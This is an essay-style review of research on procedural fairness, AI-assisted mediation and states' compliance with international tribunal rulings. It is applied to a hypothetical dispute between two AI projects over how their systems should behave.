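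Diamond and Zeisel admired the experiments but doubted their comparison of court systems. European trials also have opposing lawyers, and some versions of the inquisitorial judge in the experiments were close to parody. They also noted that the experiments on when people want a third party to decide forbade compromise, which is how most real lawsuits end. The results are better evidence that people want some control over how their case is presented than that one country's courts are superior.

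*Procedure and outcome effects on reactions to adjudicated resolution of conflicts* (1980), a study on which Thibaut and Walker also worked, comes closer to B's position after a loss. The researchers led 111 male undergraduates to believe they had been accused of wrongdoing. The students knew they were innocent, so anyone found guilty knew the verdict was wrong. Participants thought the verdict fairer, more satisfying and more accurate when it followed an adversary trial. But they had no way to defy it, so the experiment measured how they felt about the verdict, not whether they would comply with it.

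People may value a hearing partly because it can change the result. Lind, Kanfer and Earley (1990), in *Voice, Control, and Procedural Justice*, tested this with 179 undergraduates who had to meet a work target. Some could give their opinion before the experimenter set the target, some only afterwards, when it was too late to change it, and some not at all. Those who spoke beforehand thought the procedure fairest, but those who spoke too late still thought it fairer than those who never spoke did. People seem to value being heard even when it can't change the result, perhaps because it shows respect.

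That is encouraging, but the stronger side could exploit it. *Voice, Control, and Belonging* (MacCoun, 2005), a review of the field, calls procedural fairness a double-edged sword. If a hearing calms people even when nobody acts on what they say, A could offer B many hearings without giving it any influence. B's officials would probably notice, since they have lawyers to read the rules and a strong interest in what the hearings achieve.

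Losers may not believe that the other side listened sincerely, even when it did. In a Swedish survey experiment and case study, Esaiasson and two colleagues found that politicians gained more acceptance by listening and explaining than by following majority opinion. But this worked only if people believed that the politicians had paid attention to them, and those who disliked the decision were reluctant to believe this.

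### The procedure against getting one's way

*Reconsidering the Role of Procedures for Decision Acceptance* (Esaiasson and colleagues, 2019) is the most direct test of whether a fair procedure makes losing acceptable. It reports 27 experiments in Sweden, mostly with high-school students, that varied both how a decision was made and what was decided. In 18 of them, participants imagined a decision, such as a ban on religious symbols in schools. In the other nine, the researchers gave school classes an average of about $290, which each class either donated to Doctors Without Borders or spent on a party.

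Participants then rated, on a seven-point scale, how willing they were to accept and comply with the decision. Esaiasson and colleagues converted the ratings to a scale from 0 to 1, so an effect of 0.17 is about one step on the original scale. These are some of the comparisons, including a later one with a random sample of 1,001 Swedish adults:

| What the researchers varied | Effect of the procedure on acceptance | Effect of getting one's way |
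|---|---|---|
| Referendum or expert officials (religious symbols, adults) | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| Experts decide with or without a discussion first (real money) | 0.02 | 0.18 |
| Neutral organisers, or organisers who force a second vote (real money) | 0.14 | 0.25 |
| Participants' own representatives in the majority or the minority (religious symbols) | 0.04 | 0.42 |
| Referendum or local council (ban on begging, national sample) | 0.02 | 0.42 |

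In the national sample, getting the outcome they wanted raised people's acceptance by about two and a half points on a seven-point scale. Holding a referendum instead of leaving the decision to the council raised it by about a seventh of a point, too little to distinguish from chance. The outcome mattered more than the procedure in all 27 experiments, with a median effect of 0.34 compared with 0.04 for the procedure. Esaiasson and colleagues understate these results when they describe the effect of the outcome as consistently about twice that of the procedure.

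In all 27 experiments, people who thought the procedure was fair were more willing to accept the decision, as earlier researchers had claimed. But people judge a procedure partly by what it gives them. In the national sample, losing lowered the perceived fairness of the procedure about twice as much as replacing the referendum with a council decision did. So if B loses and tells an interviewer that it rejects the result because the process was unfair, the process may have little to do with B's rejection.

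This makes it less likely that a well-designed tribunal would reconcile B to option X. But the experiments mostly compared one respectable procedure with another, in a country where people already accept all of them. They didn't compare a fair procedure with having no procedure, which is the alternative that A and B face. The closest case to open rigging was when organisers forced a second vote, which reduced acceptance and had one of the largest effects of any procedure. A and B may gain more by ruling out obvious cheating than by searching for the best of several decent methods. Choosing representatives by lot instead of electing them made no significant difference to acceptance in either of two experiments, which is mildly reassuring about lotteries.

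Losing also mattered less when the decision was real. The median effect of getting one's way was about 0.40 when participants imagined the decision and 0.20 when their class was deciding about actual money. The topic doesn't explain the difference, because the two imagined versions of the money question gave effects above 0.5, though with only 57 and 65 participants. Perhaps people overestimate how much they will resent a loss, or perhaps the students accepted it because they had discussed the matter with classmates they would see the next day. The second explanation would fit the models in which parties comply for the sake of later dealings. Esaiasson and colleagues add that fair procedures may build trust in an authority over many decisions, which experiments on a single decision can't detect.

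A party may be harder to reconcile to an outcome it thinks is morally wrong. Linda Skitka and Elizabeth Mullen surveyed Americans before and after federal agents seized Elián González, a Cuban boy, from his relatives in Miami in 2000 so that he could return to his father. Among people with strong moral convictions about where he belonged, those convictions predicted whether they accepted the outcome, but their earlier views of how fairly the authorities were acting did not. Jaime Napier and Tom Tyler reanalysed the data in 2008 and argued that fairness still mattered to people with strong convictions. The researchers disagree about how much moral conviction weakens the effect of a fair procedure, but any such weakening would apply to the dispute between A and B.

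### Whether being heard matters everywhere

Most of the early experiments took place in Western countries, where people expect to have a say. In *Culture and Procedural Justice*, Brockner, Ackerman and colleagues (2001) asked whether people elsewhere mind as much when nobody consults them. They expected this to depend on power distance, the degree to which people regard inequality between those with and without authority as natural or desirable.

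In the first experiment, 136 American business students and 118 Chinese students in a trade programme imagined working for a company that was reorganising. Some read that their new manager repeatedly asked for their views, and others read that the manager announced decisions without asking. They then rated their commitment to the company from 1 to 5. Not being consulted lowered average commitment from 3.57 to 2.63 among the Americans, but only from 3.60 to 3.27 among the Chinese.

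A second experiment compared 183 Americans with 114 Mexicans. On a scale from 1 to 7, being ignored lowered commitment by 1.5 points among the Americans and 1 point among the Mexicans. In both experiments, participants from the two countries were about equally committed when the manager consulted them and differed only when he didn't. A and B therefore have little reason to leave out a hearing just because one of them comes from a more hierarchical society. A hearing will matter to the side that expects one, and in these experiments consultation also raised commitment among participants who didn't expect it.

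The gap between countries is smaller than it first appears. National differences in the effect of being consulted explained only 2 or 3 per cent of the variation in commitment. Part of the gap arose because the Chinese students saw less contrast between the two managers. They rated the manager who ignored people 2.9 out of 5 for trying to involve them, while the Americans rated him 1.6.

Brockner and colleagues argue that beliefs about hierarchy, rather than nationality itself, explain the gap. Their second experiment supports this, since those beliefs still predicted people's reactions after the researchers controlled for nationality. In the first experiment, neither had a clear effect once the analysis included both. Van den Bos, Brockner, van den Oudenalder and colleagues tested the idea more directly by using cues to make participants think about either high or low power distance, regardless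 of what was normal in their country. Emphasising high power distance weakened people's reactions to having a voice, just as coming from a high-power-distance culture did. *Voice or Consistency* cites research showing that such beliefs also vary among people within one country, so a national average is a poor guide to any particular negotiator.

These experiments were about loyalty to an employer, and participants didn't know whether the changes at the company would help or hurt them. A government also probably wouldn't see a rival as a superior entitled to ignore it. Officials from a hierarchical society may defer to their own leaders but still object strongly when a foreign project doesn't consult them.

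### Punishing people who cooperate

In the models of repeated disputes, A complies because B would otherwise stop cooperating. This assumes that the parties punish only those who break the agreement. *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies* (Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter, 2008) found that people in many places also punish those who cooperate.

They ran the same experiment with 1,120 university students in 16 cities, from Boston and Copenhagen to Chengdu and Riyadh. Students played in groups of four. In each of ten rounds, every student received 20 tokens and decided how many to put into a common pot. Each token in the pot paid 0.4 tokens to each of the four members. If everyone contributed everything, each would get 32 tokens instead of 20, but each student could earn more by keeping their own tokens and sharing in what the others gave.

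In one version, students could also punish each other after seeing the contributions. For each token a student spent on punishment, the target lost three. In Boston, students mostly punished people who had contributed less than the punisher. In Muscat and Athens, they also spent heavily on punishing people who had contributed at least as much as the punisher.

With punishment available, students in Boston contributed 90 per cent of their tokens on average, and students in Athens 29 per cent. Across the 16 cities, average contributions were lower where cooperators were punished more, with a correlation of −0.90. The option to punish raised contributions in 11 cities, though only weakly in some, and made no significant difference in the other five.

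Revenge probably explains much of the punishment of cooperators. Students who had lost tokens to punishment in one round were more likely to punish cooperators in the next, perhaps because they guessed who had punished them. Students also punished cooperators more in countries where people trusted the law less and were more tolerant of tax evasion and fare dodging. This is a reason for A and B to let an agreed body impose penalties, so that the penalized party is less tempted to treat them as an attack by its rival.

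The pattern doesn't follow a simple division between East and West. Students in Chengdu punished cooperators slightly less than students in Zurich, Bonn or Copenhagen did. The Chengdu students contributed 8 tokens on average without punishment and 13.9 with it, close to the 14.1 in Melbourne. They are hardly representative of China, but their results give no reason to think that Chinese and American participants understand sanctions in incompatible ways.

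Herrmann and colleagues drew each group from a single city, so their results can't show what would happen if students from Boston and Chengdu played each other, which is the case that matters for A and B. The students also didn't learn who had punished them. A government usually knows who imposed sanctions on it, so it can more easily retaliate against the right target.

### International organisations and policy elites

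Dellmuth, Scholte and Tallberg (2019), in *Institutional Sources of Legitimacy for International Organisations*, tested whether people still care about procedure when an authority is far away and they have never voted for it. They ran a survey experiment in four countries in different parts of the world. They described organisations dealing with the economy, climate or security and varied what participants read about how each one worked and what it achieved. Both affected how legitimate participants thought the organisation was. Participants thought it more legitimate when it was described as democratic, expert or fair.

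So procedure still matters at the international level, and in more than one region. But thinking that an organisation is legitimate is different from obeying it when it rules against one's own country. The Swedish experiments suggest that the difference is large, since fair procedures improved people's opinion of the process but did little to make them accept the outcome.

Citizens also don't negotiate treaties, so Hafner-Burton, LeVeck and colleagues (2014), in *Decision Maker Preferences for International Legal Cooperation*, gave 92 American policy elites and 509 university students the same tasks and asked them about a hypothetical trade agreement. Participants were more willing to ratify the agreement when it included a way to enforce it, which counts against the worry that governments will sign only what nobody can enforce. Participants who were better at anticipating other people's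 moves were also more willing to ratify, and this skill had about twice as much effect as enforcement. Elites and students showed similar patterns, which gives some reason to take experiments on students seriously.

The same researchers found that elites are harder to satisfy in one respect. In *The Role of Self-Interest in Elite Bargaining* (2014), 102 policy and business elites, averaging 21 years' experience, played the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide a sum of money and neither gets anything if the other refuses. A player who cared only about the money would accept any positive offer. The elites rejected low offers more often than students or members of the public did, and the more experienced ones tended to demand more.

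B's negotiators may therefore reject an offer only slightly better than B's fallback because they find it insulting, although the bargaining models assume that B signs anything worth more than its fallback. This strengthens the case for guaranteeing the loser a minimum that looks respectable, not merely one that is better than walking out.

### AI as a mediator or judge

A and B could ask an AI system to help them reach a decision. The best-known experiment on this is Tessler, Bakker and colleagues' *AI Can Help Humans Find Common Ground in Democratic Deliberation* (2024). They built a system called the Habermas Machine, after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, and tested it with 5,734 people in the United Kingdom.

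Each member of a small group wrote an opinion on a political question. A language model then drafted several statements meant to express what the group had in common. A second model predicted how each member would rank the drafts, and a voting rule combined the predicted rankings to pick a winner. The members criticised the winning draft, and the system used their criticisms to write a revised statement.

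Participants preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators 56 per cent of the time, and groups were less divided afterwards. The revised statements gave noticeable weight to the minority's criticisms rather than simply repeating the majority's view. This is evidence that an AI can find wording that people on both sides will endorse.

The Habermas Machine is designed to find common ground, but a resolution procedure is for disputes in which the parties have already failed to find it. Nobody in the experiment had to carry out a decision they had opposed. The participants also lived in one country and had no reason to suspect that the machine belonged to their opponents. If one AI project supplies the mediator, the other will wonder which outcomes the mediator was trained to favor. Both sides would want to inspect it or have a third party build it.

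*Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground Between Israeli and Palestinian Peacebuilders* (Konya et al., 2025) describes rounds of online dialogue held between April and July 2024, during the war in Gaza. More than 100 people from civil society on both sides took part. Language models helped turn their answers into joint statements, and a ranking method favoured statements with support from both sides. At least 84 per cent of the participants on each side agreed with each of the final statements, which included demands to world leaders.

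This is remarkable given the circumstances, but the participants were peacebuilders, who had already chosen to work with the other side. The project also had no comparison group without AI, so it is hard to say how much the technology contributed. It does show that people from two sides of a war will use such a tool together, and that the tool can produce text both sides will sign.

Some people may be less willing to take part in a discussion if AI helps run it. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Deliberation*, surveyed 1,850 people in Germany, telling some that AI would help run a public discussion and others that humans would run it. Those told about AI were less willing to join and expected a worse discussion. The difference was smaller among people with a good opinion of AI. If the public distrusts an AI mediator, a government could find it harder to defend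 an unwelcome result at home.

An AI that gives a binding ruling faces a similar penalty. In *Having Your Day in Robot Court* (2022), Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia asked people to judge the fairness of legal proceedings with either a human or an AI judge. People rated the human judge as fairer, but they rated the AI judge higher when it gave the parties a hearing and they could understand its decision, which could make up for its disadvantage. So the early findings about voice seem to apply to AI as well. For A and B, this counts against a sealed computation that reports only X or Y, even if it is the most accurate method available.

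### From participants to governments

The experiments look too optimistic for governments, because groups generally compete more fiercely than individuals in games where players can cooperate or exploit each other. Wildschut and colleagues confirmed this in *Beyond the Group Mind* (2003), a review of many such experiments. Groups tend to expect other groups to be greedy, and their members can justify selfish choices to each other as loyalty. A negotiating team that reports to a cabinet would be prone to both.

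Other differences might make governments better at accepting losses than students are. Officials can take months to decide, they have lawyers to explain what the agreement requires, and they deal with the same foreign governments for decades. A minister who finds a ruling outrageous may still comply because the ministry wants to win the next case.

The main weakness of the experiments is that almost none of the participants could reject a decision and leave with something valuable, as A can by finishing a system alone. In the model of repeated coin tosses, a fair hearing that made complying half a point more attractive would lower A's threshold only from 0.8 to about 0.78. Guaranteeing the loser 3 points lowers it to 0.5 without changing how A feels about the procedure.

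## What states did when an agreed tribunal ruled against them

Governments have been losing cases before international tribunals for more than two hundred years. Unlike the students in most experiments, they could usually ignore the ruling and keep what was in dispute, but most complied. This offers projects A and B only limited reassurance, because states choose which disputes to submit, and several of the rulings they defied concerned things they thought vital.

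### How often losers comply

The longest record is of arbitration, in which two states appoint one or more people to decide a particular dispute. A. M. Stuyt's *Survey of International Arbitrations* covers 467 arbitrations between 1794 and 1989. Stuyt reports on compliance in only 220 of them, and the parties complied in 206 of those, or 94 per cent. He doesn't explain what he counted as compliance, and the true rate could be as low as 44 per cent if states defied the award in every case he doesn't report on.

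For permanent courts, the most favourable figures come from disputes over territory, rivers and the sea. Mitchell and Hensel (2007), in *Compliance with ICJ/PCIJ Decisions on Territorial, River, and Maritime Issues*, list the decisions on such disputes by the International Court of Justice (ICJ), the main court of the United Nations, and by its predecessor. They count a case as compliance if both sides accepted the decision and carried it out. By May 2007 both sides had done so in 28 of 29 cases, although in three of those 28 one side had first gone back to court. Both sides complied in all nine cases where neither state was a democracy.

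The one failure resembles A and B more than any of the successes do. In 1977 Hungary and Czechoslovakia agreed to jointly build a system of dams on the Danube. Hungary later pulled out, largely because it feared environmental damage, and Slovakia went ahead with its own version. In 1997 the court ruled that both had acted illegally, and ten years later they were still negotiating over how to carry out the judgment.

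Mitchell and Hensel's list also leaves out some famous refusals because they weren't about territory, rivers or maritime rights, such as Albania's refusal to pay Britain for warships that struck mines in the Corfu Channel. The list counts Iceland as having complied with two 1974 fishing judgments, though Iceland had refused to appear in court. Within two years of the judgments, Iceland had won most of the fish by extending its fishing limits further and confronting British trawlers at sea.

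In *Adjudicating in Anarchy* (2004), Tom Ginsburg and Richard McAdams classified a broader sample of 92 ICJ disputes from 1947 to 2003 by how the court had obtained its authority. Sometimes both states sign a special agreement to submit an existing dispute. In other cases, they have consented in advance, either through a treaty that refers any disagreement about its terms to the court or by accepting the court's jurisdiction over legal disputes in general.

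| Rulings | Cases with a known outcome | Compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Arbitrations, 1794–1989 (Stuyt) | 220 of 467 | 94% |
| Territory, rivers and sea, to 2007 (Mitchell and Hensel) | 29 of 29 | 97% |
| ICJ, special agreement (Ginsburg and McAdams) | 14 of 15 | 86% |
| ICJ, treaty clause (Ginsburg and McAdams) | 15 of 47 | 60% |
| ICJ, general acceptance in advance (Ginsburg and McAdams) | 10 of 30 | 40% |

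The last three rows suggest that states comply more often when they have agreed to submit the particular dispute. This would be a problem for A and B, who want to fix a procedure before they know what they will argue about. But the 40 per cent comes from only four successes and six failures, and Ginsburg and McAdams recorded no outcome for most of the other cases that reached the court without a special agreement.

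Eric Posner and John Yoo used figures like these to argue that only "dependent" tribunals are effective, as Helfer and Slaughter (2005) summarise in *Why States Create International Tribunals*. States set up these tribunals for one dispute and staff them with judges whom governments can reward or punish. Posner and Yoo argue that independent judges are more likely to follow their own ideals or serve third parties, and that losing states then ignore them. Helfer and Slaughter reject this argument. Llamzon (2008), in *Jurisdiction and Compliance in Recent Decisions of the International Court of Justice*, also doubts that a weak form of consent makes defiance likely. He finds substantial though imperfect compliance with the court's final judgments since the mid-1980s.

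*Compliance with final judgments of the International Court of Justice since 1987* (Paulson, 2004) is even more positive. Paulson defines compliance as accepting the judgment as final and reasonably performing its obligations in good faith. By that standard, every judgment he examined led to significant efforts to comply, and most led to full compliance and ended the underlying dispute. He also cites a warning from the court's registrar, Philippe Couvreur, that compliance is hard to determine, because a government's declarations may not match its conduct and a judgment's effects may appear only long afterwards. For example, Thailand withdrew from the temple of Preah Vihear after losing it to Cambodia in 1962, and every count includes this as compliance, but the two countries were fighting along the same border in July 2025.

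### The disputes that never reach a tribunal

A high compliance rate may mean only that states submit the disputes they are willing to lose. Suppose they have 60 minor disputes and 60 grave ones. They send all the minor ones to a tribunal and comply with 58 of the rulings, but they send only five of the grave ones and comply with one. The overall compliance rate is 59 out of 65, or 91 per cent, but the rate for grave disputes is only one in five, and nobody knows whether states would have complied in the 55 they didn't submit.

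George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom made a similar argument about treaties in *Is the Good News About Compliance Good News About Cooperation?* (1996). They argued that states mostly keep their treaties without any threat of punishment because most treaties require little of them. Other scholars had concluded from the same record that punishment matters little. Downs and his colleagues called a treaty deep if it makes states depart a long way from what they would have done without it. States have more to gain by cheating on a deep treaty, so it needs stronger punishment to hold. An agreement that made A help build a machine it considers wicked would be very deep, so the good record of ordinary treaties is little evidence that A would keep it.

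In *Decision Control and the Pursuit of Binding Conflict Management*, Gent and Shannon (2011) describe arbitration and adjudication as highly effective at ending conflicts but rarely used between states. Their 2010 article on territorial, maritime and river claims found that binding rulings ended such claims more reliably than non-binding methods did. That success may be due partly to the tribunals and partly to the kinds of dispute governments are willing to submit to them.

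The bias could also run the other way, because two sides that can predict a ruling may settle without one, leaving harder disputes for the judges. Beth Simmons's *Capacity, Commitment, and Compliance* (2002), a study of territorial disputes, found that states were more likely to agree to arbitrate when domestic politics kept them from negotiating concessions. So the disputes that reach a tribunal aren't all easy. But a border can be politically difficult without being vital, and governments rarely submit anything they think their survival depends on.

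### What the losers had to give up

Since the rates mix trivial losses with serious ones, individual cases are more informative about A and B.

| Loser and ruling | What it had to give up | How it had consented | What it did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain, *Alabama* claims (1872) | $15.5 million in gold | A treaty on this dispute | Paid within a year |
| Argentina, Beagle Channel (1977) | Three islands | An agreement on this dispute | Declared the award void, nearly went to war, settled in 1984 |
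| United States, Nicaragua (1986) | Its support for armed rebels | General acceptance in advance | Had already left the case, and ignored the judgment |
| Nigeria, Bakassi (2002) | An inhabited peninsula | General acceptance in advance | Left between 2006 and 2008 |
| China, South China Sea (2016) | Claims to resources across much of the sea | A treaty providing for arbitration | Never took part, and called the award void |
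| Gabon, islands near Equatorial Guinea (2025) | Its claim to three small islands | An agreement on this dispute | Said the neighbours would have to talk |

During the American Civil War, British shipyards supplied the Confederacy with the *Alabama* and other raiders, which destroyed many Union merchant ships. The US senator Charles Sumner wanted Britain to pay for prolonging the war as well, a claim worth around $2 billion. In 1871 the two governments agreed to send the dispute to five arbitrators in Geneva, who set such indirect claims aside before deciding the rest. If they hadn't, Britain would probably have withdrawn. The arbitrators ordered Britain to pay about £3.2 million, which was painful but bearable for a government that spent roughly £70 million a year.

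The same treaty sent other disputes to other panels. Britain lost the San Juan Islands, off what is now Washington State, but won $5.5 million for American fishing in Canadian waters, which the United States paid under protest. Each side therefore had a chance of winning something and a reason to keep the arrangement going. A and B could do the same by submitting several disputes together, if the stakes were comparable.

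Nigeria had much to lose in its dispute with Cameroon over the Bakassi peninsula, where most people considered themselves Nigerian. It argued from the start that the International Court of Justice (ICJ) had no authority to hear Cameroon's case. Before the judgment, Kofi Annan, then the UN secretary-general, got both presidents to promise to respect it. When the court awarded the peninsula to Cameroon, Nigeria hesitated to comply, so the UN set up a joint commission, which spent years working out the details. In 2006 the two presidents signed a timetable for withdrawal, with Britain, France, Germany and the United States as witnesses. Nigerian soldiers left within weeks, Nigerian officials stayed in part of the peninsula for two more years, and residents got five years of special protection after that.

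Nigeria complied even though its consent was of the supposedly weak kind. It also had time to comply, a guarantee for the people it was leaving behind, and powerful witnesses. Jones (2014), in *Why Comply*, counts pressure from the international community among the influences on compliance with ICJ judgments, and Nigeria was under pressure from governments whose goodwill it needed. Libya similarly withdrew from the Aouzou Strip, but more quickly, after it lost to Chad in 1994. UN observers monitored the withdrawal and certified that it was complete.

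Compliance matters less if the winner can collect without the loser's help. After the revolution of 1979 and the seizure of the American embassy in Tehran, Iran and the United States set up a claims tribunal with three Iranian, three American and three neutral judges. The United States moved part of Iran's frozen money to a foreign bank, which paid successful American claimants directly. By 2004 the tribunal had dealt with nearly all of about 3,900 claims, awarding more than $2 billion to Americans and about $1 billion to Iranians. This arrangement is an example of the deposit in the models of compliance, and it worked even though the two governments had broken off diplomatic relations. But the claims were mostly about money, and a bank could hold the deposit.

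Gabon's response is harder to judge because the ruling is recent. Gabonese soldiers occupied Mbanié, the largest of the three islands, in 1972. In 2016 Gabon and Equatorial Guinea agreed to ask the ICJ which legal titles applied, without asking it to draw the boundary. The court found in May 2025 that Equatorial Guinea had the better title to the islands. A senior official of the Gabonese presidency responded that the two countries couldn't move away from each other and would have to talk. This is much milder than calling the judgment void, but whether Gabon leaves the island will be stronger evidence of compliance.

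### Refusals

In 1971, Argentina agreed to arbitrate its dispute with Chile over islands at the mouth of the Beagle Channel. By the time the award came in 1977, a military junta had replaced the government that signed the agreement, and it was unwilling to give up the islands or the sea around them. The junta declared the award void in January 1978 and was about to invade in December when Pope John Paul II offered to mediate.

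The mediation took six years. Chile accepted the pope's proposal, but Argentina stalled until it lost the Falklands War and its junta fell. Under the treaty of 1984, Chile kept the islands and Argentina got most of the disputed waters. Argentina never accepted the award itself, but it recognised the arbitrators' decision about the land in exchange for the waters, which it wanted more. Guaranteeing Argentina a similar share of the waters in 1977 might have avoided the crisis.

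Nicaragua sued the United States at the International Court of Justice (ICJ) in 1984 for mining its harbours and arming the rebels known as the Contras. Three days before Nicaragua filed, the US government had tried to exclude Central American disputes from its acceptance of the court's jurisdiction. When the court ruled that the case could go ahead, the United States left the proceedings, and it later withdrew its general acceptance of the court's jurisdiction. It lost in 1986 and went on supporting the Contras. Nicaragua turned to the UN Security Council, which can act to enforce ICJ judgments, but the United States vetoed the attempt. A new Nicaraguan government dropped the country's claim for compensation in 1991.

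China never took part in the case the Philippines brought over the South China Sea in 2013. Both countries belong to the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, which allows a member to start arbitration without the other's agreement. China argued that the dispute was really about sovereignty and maritime boundaries, which the tribunal had no power to decide. The arbitrators disagreed and ruled in July 2016 that China had no legal basis for claiming historic rights to resources beyond what the convention allows. China called the award null and void. Later that year, after a friendlier Philippine president visited Beijing, China let Filipino fishermen return to one disputed reef, but as a concession it could withdraw.

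The leading AI projects are American and Chinese, so their governments' mixed record is relevant here. The United States accepted a 1984 ICJ judgment that divided fishing grounds in the Gulf of Maine between it and Canada. But on matters they considered vital, the United States and China each denied that their earlier consent covered the case and relied on their strength. India responded similarly in August 2025, when it said it had never recognised an arbitral court that had interpreted its river treaty with Pakistan.

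In these cases, compliance was more closely related to how well the loser could do by refusing than to how specifically it had consented. Argentina had consented to the exact dispute and still refused, while Nigeria had consented only in general terms and complied. Nigeria needed good relations with the governments that witnessed its withdrawal. The United States and China had excellent fallbacks, in the sense used for A and B, because each could keep what it wanted with modest diplomatic damage and neither the court nor the smaller state could stop it.

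A government may also want to comply but be unable to. In 2004 the ICJ told the United States to review the convictions of Mexican prisoners whom police had not informed of their right to contact their consulate. President George W. Bush ordered state courts to comply, Texas refused, and the US Supreme Court held in 2008 that neither the judgment nor the president's order bound Texas. Texas executed one of the prisoners that August. If A's government signs an agreement but a private company runs the system, A will need domestic law that lets the government make the company comply.

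### Whether a ruling gives leaders cover at home

A leader who might look weak for giving up an island voluntarily can blame the judges if a court orders it. Allee and Huth (2006), in *Legitimizing Dispute Settlement*, argue that governments go to court partly for this political cover. They examined nearly 1,500 rounds of talks over disputed territory and found that leaders were more likely to choose a legal ruling when they were highly accountable to domestic opponents and when the dispute mattered a lot to people at home. Simmons associates arbitration with domestic deadlock, which fits this explanation.

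This evidence concerns why leaders choose a court, and leaves open whether a ruling gives them political cover after they lose. An online experiment with 494 Indians tested that more directly. Participants read that India had decided to give China or Pakistan two of three disputed islands, and some also read that an international court had ordered it. When the islands went to China, the ruling roughly tripled the odds that a respondent would give a more favourable opinion of the concession, after allowing for factors such as age and trust in China. The effect was nearly as large for Pakistan.

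That looks much better for procedures than the results of the Swedish experiments, probably because the court ruling was compared with a government simply giving way, not with another decent procedure. But the ruling didn't make respondents less worried that China or Pakistan would demand more, so it helped with embarrassment but not with the commitment problem. The islands were also imaginary and uninhabited.

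Some leaders have gained more political cover by defying a ruling than by accepting it. In 2012 the ICJ gave Colombia the islands it disputed with Nicaragua but gave Nicaragua a large area of the surrounding sea. Colombia is a democracy and its people cared a great deal about the case. According to Allee and Huth, leaders want a ruling under those conditions. But President Juan Manuel Santos condemned the judgment, withdrew Colombia from the treaty that had given the court jurisdiction and later said that the ruling couldn't apply until the two countries made a treaty. Argentina's elected government did use political cover for the 1984 settlement, but it came from a pope and a referendum, in which about 82 per cent of voters backed the settlement.

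Political cover would probably help B's leaders more if they had asked for the ruling, since they could then say that accepting the loss was necessary to avoid a race. It would help less if the public thought foreigners had imposed the procedure. A government with no organised opposition may have little need for cover, or may find it hard to blame a court for a decision when everyone knows the government could have refused.

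### A standing court for trade

Disputes at the World Trade Organization (WTO) are closer than those at the ICJ to the repeated kind, in which a loser complies to preserve its future gains. WTO members have brought more than 600 complaints since 1995. A panel hears each case, and under the original rules the loser could appeal to a standing Appellate Body of seven people. The ruling took effect unless every member, including the winner, voted to reject it. Under the earlier trade system, the loser alone could block a ruling.

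The loser then gets a reasonable period to change its policy, usually no more than 15 months. If it doesn't, the winner can ask for permission to retaliate, for example by raising tariffs, but only by about as much as the violation costs it. William Davey, who had run the WTO's legal affairs division, estimated that losers successfully implemented rulings in roughly four out of five cases in the first decade.

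Retaliation works best between countries with similar economic power. The United States lost an appeal over its steel tariffs in November 2003, and the European Union prepared tariffs on about $2.2 billion of American goods, many from states that mattered in the next presidential election. President Bush lifted the steel tariffs within a month. Antigua, with fewer than 100,000 people, won a case against American restrictions on online gambling. It got permission to suspend $21 million a year in American intellectual property rights, but the United States kept the restrictions.

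The World Trade Organization had no good response when the United States, its most powerful member, objected to its appeal judges. American governments of both parties complained that the Appellate Body was imposing obligations that members had never agreed to, especially over duties on unfairly cheap imports. Appointments need consensus, so the United States could block them, and by December 2019 too few judges were left to hear an appeal. A government that loses a case can now stop the ruling from taking effect by appealing to the empty body. Indonesia did this after losing a case about nickel exports, and the United States did it after losing several about steel and aluminium tariffs. In 2025 the United States was still blocking appointments, although 130 members had asked to start filling the seats.

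In 2020 the European Union, China and others set up a substitute for the World Trade Organization's appeals body, in which appeals go to arbitrators and the participants promise to accept the result. Japan joined in 2023 and Britain in 2025, but the United States and India stayed out. In July 2025 the arbitrators ruled largely for the European Union in a case about Chinese court orders that stopped companies from enforcing patents abroad. China had helped create the rules and argued its case under them, whereas it refused to take part in the South China Sea arbitration. It trades heavily with the other members and wins cases against them too.

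A and B could face the same problem as the Appellate Body. A party that loses too often may block appointments until the tribunal can't work, rather than challenge individual rulings. A and B could prevent this by letting judges stay until they are replaced, or by giving a third party the power to fill empty seats.

The trade system may also be unable to settle disputes over AI at all. The United States insists that each country judges its own national security needs and that WTO panels can't review that judgment. It gave this answer when China complained in 2022 about American restrictions on advanced chips. A government could just as easily give it about almost any decision on the most powerful AI systems.

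### When the dispute is about right and wrong

Most of these cases concern land, fish or money, which governments can measure and often divide. For example, Argentina could take the sea and leave Chile the islands. A and B can't divide X and Y this way. Satellite images can also show whether soldiers have left a peninsula, but B could publicly comply with a ruling for X while secretly running a copy that follows Y.

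Courts also had a text to apply. When a state loses a territorial case, the court has found its legal claim weaker, but its leaders can still believe that the land is morally theirs. No treaty covers whether a machine should obey a government, so judges would have to apply their own convictions or a rule that A and B wrote for them. If A and B could agree on a rule clear enough to decide the case, they would already have settled most of their dispute.

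Trade tribunals have handled moral disagreement mainly by avoiding it. The European Union bans products from commercial seal hunts because many Europeans think the hunts are cruel. In 2014 the Appellate Body accepted that a country may restrict trade to protect public morals, but found that the exceptions to the ban treated some hunters unfairly. The EU rewrote the exceptions and kept the ban. In a case about imported books and films, the United States challenged China's rules on which companies could import them, but not its right to censor them. Each side kept its moral standard within its own market, but A and B can't do the same because that would give B what it asked for.

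In 1998 the EU lost a case about its ban on meat from cattle treated with growth hormones, but it kept the ban. Arbitrators let the United States put extra tariffs on $116.8 million of European goods a year, and in 2009 the two sides agreed that the EU would import more hormone-free beef instead. Compensating the winner instead of complying works when the winner mainly wants sales. If A wins a ruling that the system must refuse to help with grave wrongs, it is hard to say what payment would compensate A for letting B ignore the ruling, or who could calculate it.

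The disputes closest to A and B's are about how a government treats its own citizens. The Inter-American Court of Human Rights, which hears such cases in Latin America, often orders a state both to compensate victims and to punish the people responsible or change its laws. In the court's first two decades or so, states often paid the compensation but routinely ignored the orders to punish people or change laws. Only Honduras appears to have complied in full with a judgment, and it took eight years.

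Japan's whaling shows how a government can comply with a ruling and still keep its position. Australia, where many people regard whaling as wrong, sued Japan in 2010. The ICJ avoided the ethical question and ruled in 2014 that Japan's Antarctic hunt wasn't really for scientific research, the only kind of hunt the whaling treaty still allowed there. Japan said it would comply and cancelled the next hunt. But in 2015 it started a new research programme with a smaller catch, and changed its acceptance of the court's jurisdiction so that nobody could easily sue it over whales again. In 2019 it left the International Whaling Commission and resumed commercial whaling in its own waters.

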